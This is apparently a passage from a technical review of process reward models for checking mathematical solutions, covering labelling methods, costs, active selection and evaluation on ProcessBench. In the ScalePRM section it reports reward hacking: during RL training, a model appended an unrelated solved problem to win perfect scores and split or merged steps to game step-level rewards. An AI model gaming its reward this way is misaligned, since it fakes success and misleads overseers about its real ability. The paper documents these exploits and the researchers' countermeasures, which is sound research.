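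They also removed parts of the reasoning from the training data of the 7-billion-parameter model. These scores combine eight checks per solution, except for the student that writes no checks:

| Reasoning in the training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| None, verdicts only | 60.0 |
| Programs and their output | 69.6 |
| Written analysis | 78.8 |
| Written analysis, programs and their output | 80.5 |

Adding the programs to the written analysis gains less than two points. The programs catch arithmetic mistakes well, but each one tests only the calculation the model writes. If the model misreads the shirt problem, its program multiplies 80 by 0.10, gets 8 and confirms the faulty step.

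With eight checks, the 7-billion-parameter student also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a discriminative PRM with ten times as many parameters, by 80.5 to 78.3. However, computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if each check runs to 3,000 tokens, eight of them need four to five times as much computation as the larger model needs to read a 600-token solution once.

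### Rewarding correct verdicts instead of imitating chains

A student that imitates reasoning chains can learn only from checks that another model wrote. Reinforcement learning lets the student write its own checks and rewards those that end in the right verdict. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) used this approach without a labelling model. Its labels come from Monte Carlo estimates with 16 completions per step, and its students are Qwen2.5 instruction models instead of reasoning models.

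For each training example, the student sees the problem, the earlier steps and one new step. The student then writes four analyses, each ending in "positive" or "negative". An analysis gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training makes analyses with above-average rewards more likely. When all four reach the same verdict, their rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from that example. This happened so often that early runs stalled after about 200 updates. The researchers fixed this by changing the update rule to keep the analyses more varied.

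The table shows the effects of reinforcement learning and written reasoning separately. All these students trained on labels based on the ratio of success rates, much like relative progress, with a threshold of 0.7 for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one.

| Training method | 1.5B student, F1 | 7B student, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on verdicts | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Imitation of selected chains | 23.1 | not reported |
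| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Almost all of the small model's improvement came from reinforcement learning. Writing out the reasoning added another 12.6 points for the larger model, probably because its analyses were good enough to be useful. The best result, 61.9, came from a different label formula that adds the change in success to the success rate. Ordinary training on the same labels gave 39.7.

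Imitation gave Xiong and colleagues a weak result, but it greatly improved ThinkPRM's 1.5-billion-parameter student. It may need better examples and a better starting model than they used. ThinkPRM's student was already a reasoning model, and the chains it imitated came from a much larger model and were filtered using human labels. Xiong and colleagues filtered their chains using noisy MC labels.

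Reinforcement learning was also sensitive to the balance of positive and negative labels. About 56.5% of the ratio labels in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's data were positive, and the researchers discarded positives in each dataset until the classes were equal. Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter student learned to approve too many steps, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

The generative student led the discriminative one by 22 points on ProcessBench, but by less than two points when Xiong and colleagues used them to help a model solve problems. Each student checked a solution as the solving model wrote it, and the solving model rewrote any step that the student rejected, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.4% without a PRM to 61.5% with the discriminative student and 63.2% with the generative one.

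Rewarding correct verdicts has the same flaw as filtering by verdict, because a bad explanation that ends in the right verdict still earns the reward. Wrong labels can do more damage with rewards than with filtering. If an MC estimate marks the faulty tax step as correct, the student gets a full reward for arguing that the step is correct and nothing for explaining the error.

### Labels from votes, without reference answers

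MC estimates need a known answer to every problem. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), first released as SPARK, used repeated checks by a labelling model instead. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. The training text was the reasoning from a randomly chosen check whose verdicts matched the majority on every step.

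Each student is a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on roughly 63,000 examples, with either the labelling model's reasoning and verdicts or the verdicts alone. The table gives each student's F1 on ProcessBench.

| How Qwen3-32B checked the solutions | Verdicts only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| With the correct answer in the prompt | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, majority on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
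| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step gave the best students. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts, and the majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting also helped without a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct checked its own solutions, the verdict-only student scored 65.1 with voting, compared with 61.8 with single checks.

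Rahman and colleagues conclude that voting can replace reference answers. They argue that a reference answer leads the labelling model to judge the steps by the final answer. That may happen, but the reference answer seems to have helped, since adding it scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher than a single check without it. The voting methods used 16 checks, while the method with the answer apparently used one. A fair test would also include a vote over 16 checks made with the reference answer.

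The students trained on reasoning did worse than those trained on verdicts only, which is more surprising because GenPRM showed a 15-point gap in the opposite direction. The difference in base models is the most likely explanation. GenPRM started from models that could already reason at length, and a verdict-only student can't use that ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct isn't a reasoning model, and it may have learned the style of Qwen3-32B's checks without the skill behind them. The StepWiser students weren't reasoning models either, but written reasoning helped them once they were trained by reinforcement learning on their own checks. Longer training text therefore may not produce a better student when the base is an ordinary instruction model.

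The order reversed when Rahman and colleagues used the students as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose to 47.4% with the student with reasoning, compared with 44.1% with the verdict-only student and 43.9% with a reward that checked the final answer. The student with reasoning produced the highest accuracy on all six benchmarks, although its lead on each of the two AIME tests was a single problem.

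The researchers attribute this to richer feedback from the written explanations. But the model in training never saw the explanations, because its reward was only the student's yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The student with reasoning may judge whole solutions more accurately but locate the first error less precisely, and ProcessBench F1 depends on locating that error.

Reasoning didn't stop the model from exploiting the rewards. In early runs, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The student then judged the appended solution and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero. Being better at finding errors wouldn't have helped the student, because the appended solution was correct. The researchers stopped this by rejecting any solution with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

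The model also exploited rewards based on the step verdicts. When part of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the model split simple operations into many trivial steps. When a different formula divided the reward among the steps, it wrote the whole solution as a single step.

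## What labelling costs and which solutions to label

The cost of labelling depends mostly on how many tokens the models generate. MC estimation samples several completions from every step of a solution. A reasoning model writes one long check of the whole solution, or several if the developer combines checks by voting. In Duan and colleagues' data, the average solution had 8.845 steps and 625 tokens, and the average check by QwQ-32B had 1,920 tokens.

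### The cost of one solution

Take a solution with ten steps of 70 tokens each, which is close to those averages. A completion from step 1 has to supply the nine missing steps, a completion from step 2 has to supply eight, and so on. Step 10 already contains the answer, so it needs no completion. With $n$ steps of $t$ tokens and $K$ completions per step, the total is:

$$K\,t\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

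Generating eight completions per step takes 8 × 70 × 45 = 25,200 tokens, 13 times as many as one check by QwQ-32B.

The models also differ in size, so the last column of the table gives a rough measure of computation, which is tokens multiplied by parameters in billions.

| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens × billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MC, completions by a 7B model | 25,200 | 176,400 |
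| MC, completions by a 72B model | 25,200 | 1,814,400 |
| One check by QwQ-32B | 1,920 | 61,440 |
| 16 checks by QwQ-32B | 30,720 | 983,040 |

With a small completing model, MC estimation takes about three times as much computation as one check. A vote over three checks therefore takes slightly more computation than MC estimation, and the 16 checks per solution that Rahman and colleagues used would take more than five times as much.

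The reasoning model's advantage over MC labelling grows with the length of the solution. If the solution has 20 steps instead of ten, the MC total rises more than fourfold, to 106,400 tokens, because there are more starting points and the completions are longer. The length of the reasoning model's check probably grows roughly in proportion to the solution. MC labelling can save some tokens by working forwards and stopping at the first step from which no completion succeeds, but that doesn't help with correct solutions.

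### Two published pipelines

Duan and colleagues estimate that Zhang and colleagues' Qwen pipeline generated over 2³⁴ tokens (17 billion) and the pipeline behind Universal-PRM over 2³² (4.3 billion). They calculated each estimate by multiplying the number of solutions, the generations per solution and the tokens per generation.

Completions account for most of the Qwen total. If a completion is half as long as a solution on average, 860,000 solutions require:

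$$860{,}000 \times 8.845 \times 8 \times 312.5 \approx 19\text{ billion tokens}$$

This figure fits the estimate but may be too low for the whole project, because Zhang and colleagues also labelled 3 million other solutions, which would take about 66 billion tokens at the same averages. Duan and colleagues misstate the effect of consensus filtering on the smaller set, writing that it removed 40% of the solutions when it kept about 40%.

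The estimate for Universal-PRM is based on four prompts per solution. Checking 690,000 solutions four times, at 1,920 tokens per check, would take 5.3 billion tokens, which also fits. However, Tan and colleagues used only three prompts, and their labelling model isn't a reasoning model, so its checks are probably shorter. On the other hand, the votes within each prompt and the splitting of solutions into steps took extra tokens. The estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

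### How ActPRM chooses solutions

The student gains little from training on a solution that it already judges correctly. Duan and colleagues' method, *ActPRM*, therefore labels a solution only when the student is uncertain about it. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's current state determines which examples to label next. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several standard strategies, including uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples a model is least certain about, and query-by-committee, which picks those on which several models disagree. ActPRM combines these two, using several small classifiers, called heads, on top of one language model as the committee.

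It processes the solutions like this:

1. The student reads a solution, and each head gives every step a score.
2. A program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores for each step.
3. The program finds the first step that the student predicts to be wrong, and ignores everything after it.
4. It counts a step as uncertain if the mean is between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation is above 0.005.
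5. If at least one step is uncertain, QwQ-32B labels the solution and the student trains on it. Otherwise the program skips the solution.

The threshold of 0.95 applies in both directions, so a mean of 0.03 counts as a confident rejection. The limit on the standard deviation is so strict that a step with a mean of 0.97 still goes to QwQ-32B if the heads' scores typically differ from that mean by one percentage point. Selection happens during training, so the selected solutions change as the student improves.

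Suppose a student model has four heads, which score the faulty tax step in the shirt solution at 0.35, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.13. The table shows invented scores for this solution and for a second version, in which step 1 wrongly calculates 25% of 80 as 25.

| Step | Tax error: mean | Tax error: st. dev. | Discount error: mean | Discount error: st. dev. |
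|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.30 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.080 |

In the version with the tax error, the student predicts that the first error is in step 4, so all four steps count. Because steps 3 and 4 are uncertain, the solution goes to QwQ-32B. If QwQ-32B checks it correctly, it finds the error in step 3 and corrects the student's prediction.

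In the other version, the student confidently rejects step 1. Its scores for the later steps are uncertain, but labelling would stop at step 1, so the program skips the solution and saves about 1,920 tokens.

### How much selection saves

Duan and colleagues tested ActPRM on 100,000 solutions that QwQ-32B had already labelled. With half the labels, the student reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3, about the same as with all of them. With 62.5% of the labels it reached 68.0, but its lead over full-data training was less than a point and could be chance.

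Matching the full-data score with half the labels might only show that the data is repetitive. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs that take both images and text as input, found that even random subsets of MC-labelled data soon came close to full-data performance. Comparing selected solutions with random ones is therefore more informative. On the same labelling budget, ActPRM beat random selection by a modest 3.3%, and selected solutions also did better in a larger comparison with 256,000 solutions.

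In ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method, selecting training data by both measures of uncertainty, the mean and the standard deviation, gave better data than selecting by either alone. Adding heads also helped. Some extra heads add little computation because they share one language model, which does nearly all the computation.

The researchers then applied ActPRM to 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 of them (53%) for labelling, although the abstract puts the share at 60%. At 1,920 tokens per check, labelling these took about 1.1 billion tokens, and skipping the rest saved nearly another billion. The student still had to read all the solutions to make the selection. By the same measure of tokens times parameters, that reading offset about 15% of the saving, because a 7-billion-parameter model needs far less compute to read 625 tokens than QwQ-32B needs to write 1,920.

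The labels for the 100,000 original solutions bring the total to 1.3 billion tokens, about 7% of the estimate for the Qwen pipeline and 30% of that for Universal-PRM. The resulting student scored slightly higher than either of their 7-billion-parameter PRMs. Most of the reduction relative to the Qwen pipeline comes from replacing MC completions with single checks, and selecting which solutions to label roughly halves the remaining tokens.

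The multimodal experiments also suggest which solutions are worth labelling. Solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps improved the student more than randomly chosen ones, while those with the lowest average MC scores made it worse, because many of their steps had wrong labels. Training on 10% of the data, chosen with a better scoring rule, matched training on all of it. But that rule needs the MC scores, so it reduces the cost of training but not of labelling.

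### Errors the student is sure about

If all four heads had scored every step of the solution with the tax error at 0.99, ActPRM would have skipped the solution, and QwQ-32B could not have corrected the mistake. The heads share a language model, so they can easily give the same wrong score. If that model has learned a false rule about sales tax, all four heads will probably apply it.

Skipping the solution at least keeps a wrong label out of the training data. Training on other solutions may also make the student less certain about this kind of step, so that QwQ-32B labels later examples. But this isn't guaranteed, and the selection rule can't measure how many such errors remain.

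The obvious remedy is to label a few of the confident cases too. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) do this in *OPV* when they choose solutions for human experts to annotate. Their verifier checks each solution several times, and they measure its consistency as the share of checks that give the most common answer. If five of eight checks put the first error in step 3, two find no error and one picks step 4, the consistency is 5/8. The experts annotate solutions whose consistency falls below a threshold, plus a small share of those with high consistency in case the verifier is overconfident.

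Repeated checks make sense when each label takes up an expert's time. They would be wasteful in ActPRM, where eight long checks could cost more than the label itself. They also don't guarantee quick progress. On the test set built by Wu and colleagues, the F1 for exact error locations was 71.1 for the original model, 70.3 at two intermediate stages and 74.7 at the end, after about 40,000 annotations in total. (This F1 is not calculated in the same way as the one for ProcessBench.)

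Randomly checking the solutions that ActPRM skips would take relatively few tokens. Labelling 2% of the 498,733 skipped solutions would take about 19 million tokens, less than 2% of the number used to label the selected ones. If the student had confidently misjudged 3% of this sample, the developer would find about 300 mistakes and could train on them. A much higher error rate would mean that the thresholds were too loose.

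### Using the solving model's uncertainty

Uncertainty can also reduce the computation needed for MC labels. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) use the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution instead of the student's. They calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose. They had each of three models write 32 solutions per problem, then kept the two most uncertain with right answers and the six most uncertain with wrong answers.

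They label every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, without checking them. For a solution with a wrong answer, they start with the step where uncertainty rises most and sample completions from it. If these do badly enough compared with completions from the problem alone, they label that step and all later ones 0 and the earlier steps 1. Otherwise, they try the step with the next-largest rise.

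They compared this with adaptive binary search, which finds the first error by repeatedly narrowing the range of steps that could contain it. On the same 1,500 solutions, their method tested 1,498 steps instead of 3,144 and generated 21.75 million tokens instead of 36.44 million, which is 40% fewer. Student models trained on 40,000 examples scored almost the same on ProcessBench, at 40.3 and 40.7. When the researchers chose solutions for their dissimilarity instead of their uncertainty, the score was 36.7.

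Uncertainty helps locate errors, but it doesn't reliably find the first one. Placing errors at random gave a much worse student, with a score of 23.5. Han and colleagues take the fact that the method usually stopped after one or two steps as evidence that uncertainty locates errors well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because completions tend to fail from any step after a mistake, so a step can fail the test without being the one that went wrong. If the uncertainty in the shirt solution rises most at step 4, the method tests step 4 first, finds no successful completions and labels the tax step correct.

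Even with the saving, the method generated 14,500 tokens per solution, about seven times as many as the average QwQ-32B check. The completions came from smaller models, so the difference in computation is less than sevenfold. A developer with access to a reasoning model that is reliable in the subject still has little reason to prefer this method.

### When a student repays its labels

A developer could skip training and have QwQ-32B check every solution. The labelling bill is worth paying only if the student will do enough checks to recover it. Let $B$ be the cost of building the student, $q$ the cost of a check by the labelling model and $s$ the cost of a check by the student. The student breaks even after this many checks:

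$$N=\frac{B}{q-s}$$

The calculation below again measures compute in tokens times billions of parameters, and it counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. QwQ-32B reads a 625-token solution and writes 1,920 tokens, so $q$ is 32 × 2,545, or 81,440. The discriminative student only reads the solution, so $s$ is 7 × 625, or 4,375. Each check by the student instead of QwQ-32B therefore saves 77,065 units.

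| Cost of building the ActPRM student | Units (billions) |
|---|---|
| 663,030 labels from QwQ-32B | 54.0 |
| Reading 1,061,763 solutions to select some | 4.6 |
| Training once on 663,030 solutions, at three times the cost of reading | 8.7 |
| **Total** | **67.3** |

The break-even point is about 874,000 checks (67.3 billion divided by 77,065). It would be about 1.43 million if the developer had labelled and trained on all 1.16 million solutions instead of a selection.

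Labels account for most of the cost, and each costs as much as one ordinary check by QwQ-32B. The student therefore has to do at least one check per label to break even, however cheap it is to run. If it replaces a vote over eight QwQ-32B checks instead of a single check, the break-even point drops to about 133,000 checks.

Best-of-64 selection reaches 874,000 checks after about 13,700 problems. Reinforcement learning can exceed that number in a single run, since 1,000 updates with 1,024 solutions each require more than a million checks. For checking 10,000 solutions once, running QwQ-32B directly or downloading an existing PRM makes more sense than training a new one.

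The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the solutions and of failed training runs, both of which raise the break-even point. It also treats the two models' checks as equally useful, although the student scored 75.0 on ProcessBench and QwQ-32B scored 81.6.

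## Testing the trained model against the model that labelled its data

Testing a trained PRM and the model that labelled its data on the same ProcessBench solutions shows how close the PRM comes to the labelling model at finding errors. Many developers rely mainly on best-of-N accuracy, which can rank PRMs in the opposite order to ProcessBench.

### Why best-of-N can mislead

Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores. The table also includes the two PRMs the team released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version, and an outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. To test the outcome model on ProcessBench, the researchers had it score each partial solution separately.

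| Scoring model | Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | MC, 860,000 solutions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 7B student | Labelling model, same solutions | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| 7B student | Human (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Consensus-filtered | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Consensus-filtered | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Whole solutions | 68.9% | 38.9 |

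The first three students rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The disagreement between the tests is even clearer for the outcome reward model, which almost matched the 72-billion-parameter PRM at choosing solutions but had half its ProcessBench score. None of the three students beat a simple majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer, so it can penalise a PRM for finding real errors. Suppose two of eight solutions to an olympiad problem reach the right answer through a faulty step, and the other six reach wrong answers. A PRM that finds every error rejects all eight and has no basis for choosing those two, while a PRM that only recognises plausible answers may well pick one of them and be marked correct.

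ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step, which show how often each PRM overlooks an error when the answer is right. A student trained on Math-Shepherd's MC labels found 3.8% of these errors, averaged over the four sources. The student trained on human labels found 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found 53.9%. A best-of-N test doesn't penalize the first student for missing these errors, because it checks only the final answer.

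The differences in best-of-N accuracy are also small. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, every reward model in the comparison scored between 95.4% and 97.9%. MC labels beat human labels by one point in the overall average, but this lead depends partly on the scoring rule. If the student trained on human labels ranks solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, its accuracy rises from 64.9% to 65.6%.

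In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-8 with the same solving model on three benchmarks. Math-Shepherd's own PRM averaged 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 60.6%, although they score 31.5 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of nearly five points on almost the same benchmarks. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of their last step, which may explain some of the difference.

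Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step each PRM scored lowest. For four older PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, it was the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. Solutions by this solving model typically have about nine steps, so chance would give about 11%. The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on the product of the step scores. These PRMs' overall scores for many solutions therefore depended mainly on the answer. The share was much lower for the two released Qwen PRMs.

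The researchers attribute the pattern to optimising PRMs for best-of-N, but MC labels could produce it without that optimisation. After the final step there is nothing left to complete, so that step's MC label depends only on whether the answer is right.

### Turning step scores into one score

The best way to combine the step scores depends on what the labels measure. A PRM trained on a labelling model's verdicts estimates the chance that each step is correct, so the product of its scores estimates the chance that every step is correct. Suppose it gives the four steps of the shirt solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.90. The product is 0.09 and the lowest score is 0.10, and both are low enough to reject the solution. The last score is 0.90 because the addition in step 4 is correct, so using that score alone would miss the error in step 3.

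A PRM trained on MC labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each point. Each estimate already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. Here are invented scores for two solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unusual route | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
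| Wrong answer, usual route | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The product and the lowest score both select the wrong solution because the unusual route looked unpromising at first, but the last score selects the right one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on MC labels, and the product or the lowest score for those trained on human or model judgments. Their detailed results only partly support this. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy under each rule, and its first three PRMs were all trained on MC labels.

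| PRM | Last | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student on Math-Shepherd data | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen student on PRM800K | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

Using the last step's score was best for only one of the three MC-trained PRMs and worst for the other two. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the choice of rule changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by less than half a point. Trying all three rules on problems with known answers is a safer way to choose than relying on the type of label, and it takes little extra computation because the step scores are the same each time.

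A PRM can also be built so that its last score describes the whole solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does this by estimating two probabilities for each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an earlier one. If $g_t$ is the probability that no uncorrected error remains after step $t$, then:

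$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In the longer shirt solution, the solver makes the tax error at step 3 and notices it at step 5. If $g$ is 0.98 before the error, a break probability of 0.9 at step 3, with no chance of repair, reduces it to about 0.10. If step 4 changes nothing and step 5 has a repair probability of 0.85 and no chance of a new error, $g$ rises to about 0.86.

This PRM was trained on a fifth of PRM800K and on labels that mark only whether a whole solution succeeded. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the PRM probably learns how solutions recover from errors mainly from the whole-solution labels. Across its beam search tests, it improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6%. Part of the gain may come from its default base model, Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM but from a newer generation.

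### Labelling models and their students

The next table compares the ProcessBench scores of labelling models and their student models. uPRM, the student model from Gadetsky and colleagues, learned from the probabilities that its own base model assigns to possible labels. Each score in its row is the average of four published figures.

| Labelling model | Its F1 | Student | Its F1 | Difference | Other information in the labels |
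|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 7B, on its verdicts alone | 46.5 | −14.7 | None |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | +12.3 | Known answers, through MC |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | +17.1 | Known answers, through MC |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Universal-PRM-7B | 74.3 | +13.1 | Known answers, in the prompt |
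| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | ActPRM | 75.0 | −6.6 | None |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | ActPRM-X | 76.0 | −5.6 | Earlier training as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | GenPRM-7B, one check | 75.2 | −6.4 | Known answers, through MC; program output |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.2 | uPRM | 48.4 | +11.2 | None |

Without voting, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 58.5, so the first student's deficit would be 12 points if the labels came from single checks.

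The 7-billion-parameter students' scores differ much less than those of the models that labelled their data. QwQ-32B scores 20 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but their best students of this size score within three points of each other. Known answers may have made up for the labelling model's weaker judgment in the Qwen2.5 pipelines. The students may also be close to the limit of what a model of that size can do without writing out its reasoning.

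ActPRM's results for each source fit the second explanation. It scored below QwQ-32B by 5.5 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH, 7.3 on OlympiadBench and 10.1 on Omni-MATH. ActPRM writes out no reasoning, which puts it at a greater disadvantage when finding an error takes several lines of work.

New labels can also improve a student that is already good. Duan and colleagues made ActPRM-X by further training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the solutions that ActPRM had selected. This raised the model's score from 73.5 to 76.0. The solutions were therefore useful to a PRM that had not been used to select them.

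A labelling model can also choose among solutions itself. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked the solution with the largest share of correct steps, it scored 65.5% on Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test. The PRM trained only on its labels scored 65.3%. Comparing solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament raised the labelling model's score to 66.6%, still below the 67.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is smaller and takes less compute to run.

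### How a student can beat its labelling model

Zhang and colleagues say their results confirm that the training teaches PRMs to assess intermediate steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score of 73.5 is good evidence that it can do this, but it can't have acquired all of this ability by copying a model that scores 61.2.

Known answers are the most obvious possible reason for a student to find more errors than its labelling model. If a solution's final answer is wrong, its Monte Carlo labels always contain an error somewhere. Consensus filtering then removes the solution if the labelling model approves every step, so these missed errors never enter the training data. As expected, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates 62.7% of errors, averaged over the four ProcessBench sources, while its labelling model locates 46.1%. The student passes 88.8% of correct solutions, and the labelling model passes 93.4%.

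In other experiments, though, filtering with known answers was not enough. On the set of 860,000 solutions, the same filter did no better than the labelling model's verdicts alone, and the student that Ding and colleagues trained on filtered data still scored more than 20 points below QwQ-32B.

Mathematical pretraining may also help the students. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen students all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, while their labelling model is a generalist. The shared base can't explain why one student scores 46.5 and another 73.5. Specialisation also doesn't make a model good at checking when prompted, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored only 45.5 on ProcessBench. A specialist may still contain mathematical knowledge that becomes useful for checking only after training. Training a general base model of the same size on the same labels would test this.

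The amount and variety of the data seem to matter more. With consensus filtering, the student trained on 1.5 million solutions scored 20 points higher than the one trained on about 350,000. The larger collection covered about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions to each from models of two generations and two sizes. The released PRM scored another seven points higher, but its published training procedure is almost the same, so the cause of that gain is unclear.

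Finally, training can average out random mistakes. Suppose the labelling model rejects the faulty tax step in 70% of the solutions that contain it and approves it in the rest, with no pattern to its mistakes. If the student can't distinguish the two groups, it minimizes its expected loss by giving them all the same score $p$:

$$L(p)=-0.3\log p-0.7\log(1-p)$$

The minimum, $p=0.3$, is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the student flags the step every time, even though only 70% of the labels for that step were right. On steps that the labelling model usually gets wrong, the same averaging makes the student wrong every time.

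ActPRM is the best evidence that the ability to critique passes from one model to another, because QwQ-32B labelled its training data without using known answers. ActPRM scored 75.0, 19 points higher than a similar model trained on human labels. The two models were also trained on different problems and solutions, so QwQ-32B's judgment may not account for the whole difference. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored about the same but is weaker evidence, because its labels were selected partly using known answers.

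### A student without step labels or known answers

uPRM tests whether a student can improve on its labelling model with no outside information about correctness. Gadetsky and colleagues use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both to judge the steps and as the base for the student. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how probable the model finds each sign. If the first error is at step $j$, the signs are all plus before that step and minus at it, and the score of this labelling is:

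$$S(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}+\log p_j^{-}$$

Here $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$. If there is no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^{+}$ over all steps.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 to the plus signs after the four steps of the shirt solution. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 0.34. The probability that it is at step 4 is about 0.26, as is the probability that there is no error. The model therefore correctly places the tax error at step 3, but only by a small margin.

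To get better judgments, the researchers score about 13 solutions together in one text, so the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. If an earlier solution has a minus sign after a similar tax error, the model may give a minus sign here a higher probability. The student proposes an error position for every solution in the batch, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the model gives the whole set of signs a high probability. After training, the student reads one solution at a time, like any other PRM.

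A language model rates any regular pattern as plausible, so marking the first step of every solution as wrong can earn a high reward, and so can marking every solution as correct. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch has one of these two labels.

On ProcessBench, the trained model scored higher than the model that labelled its data on all four sets of problems. Its F1 was 58.3 on GSM8K, compared with 49.8 for the labelling model, and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 26.6. It still checks solutions to hard problems poorly. On Omni-MATH, it locates 34% of the errors and accepts only 48% of the correct solutions. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained on human labels.

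The researchers credit the gain to scoring solutions together. But they don't report a student trained on scores for single solutions, so averaging over many noisy judgments may explain part of the gain. The baseline is also weak, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had to answer with a plus or minus sign and no written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' students, which learned from written checks by the same model, scored above 60. Those students trained on different solutions, but their scores still suggest that a developer without known answers should ask for written checks first.

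uPRM also benefits indirectly from human work, because many of its training solutions are convincing wrong ones that Lightman and colleagues selected for PRM800K. An unselected collection might contain fewer instructive mistakes.

Gadetsky and colleagues report that uPRM chooses solutions about as well as PRMs trained on human or MC labels. It averaged 60.1% in their best-of-8 test, where the others scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. They conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. This may be true, but their test is weak evidence for it because the best and worst PRMs scored almost the same.

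uPRM did more for small solving models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 14.6% of the problems correctly with one attempt and 31.7% when uPRM could draw on 256. The best search method beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. The advantage was smaller for larger solving models, whose majority votes were already hard to beat.

### Other kinds of error and other subjects

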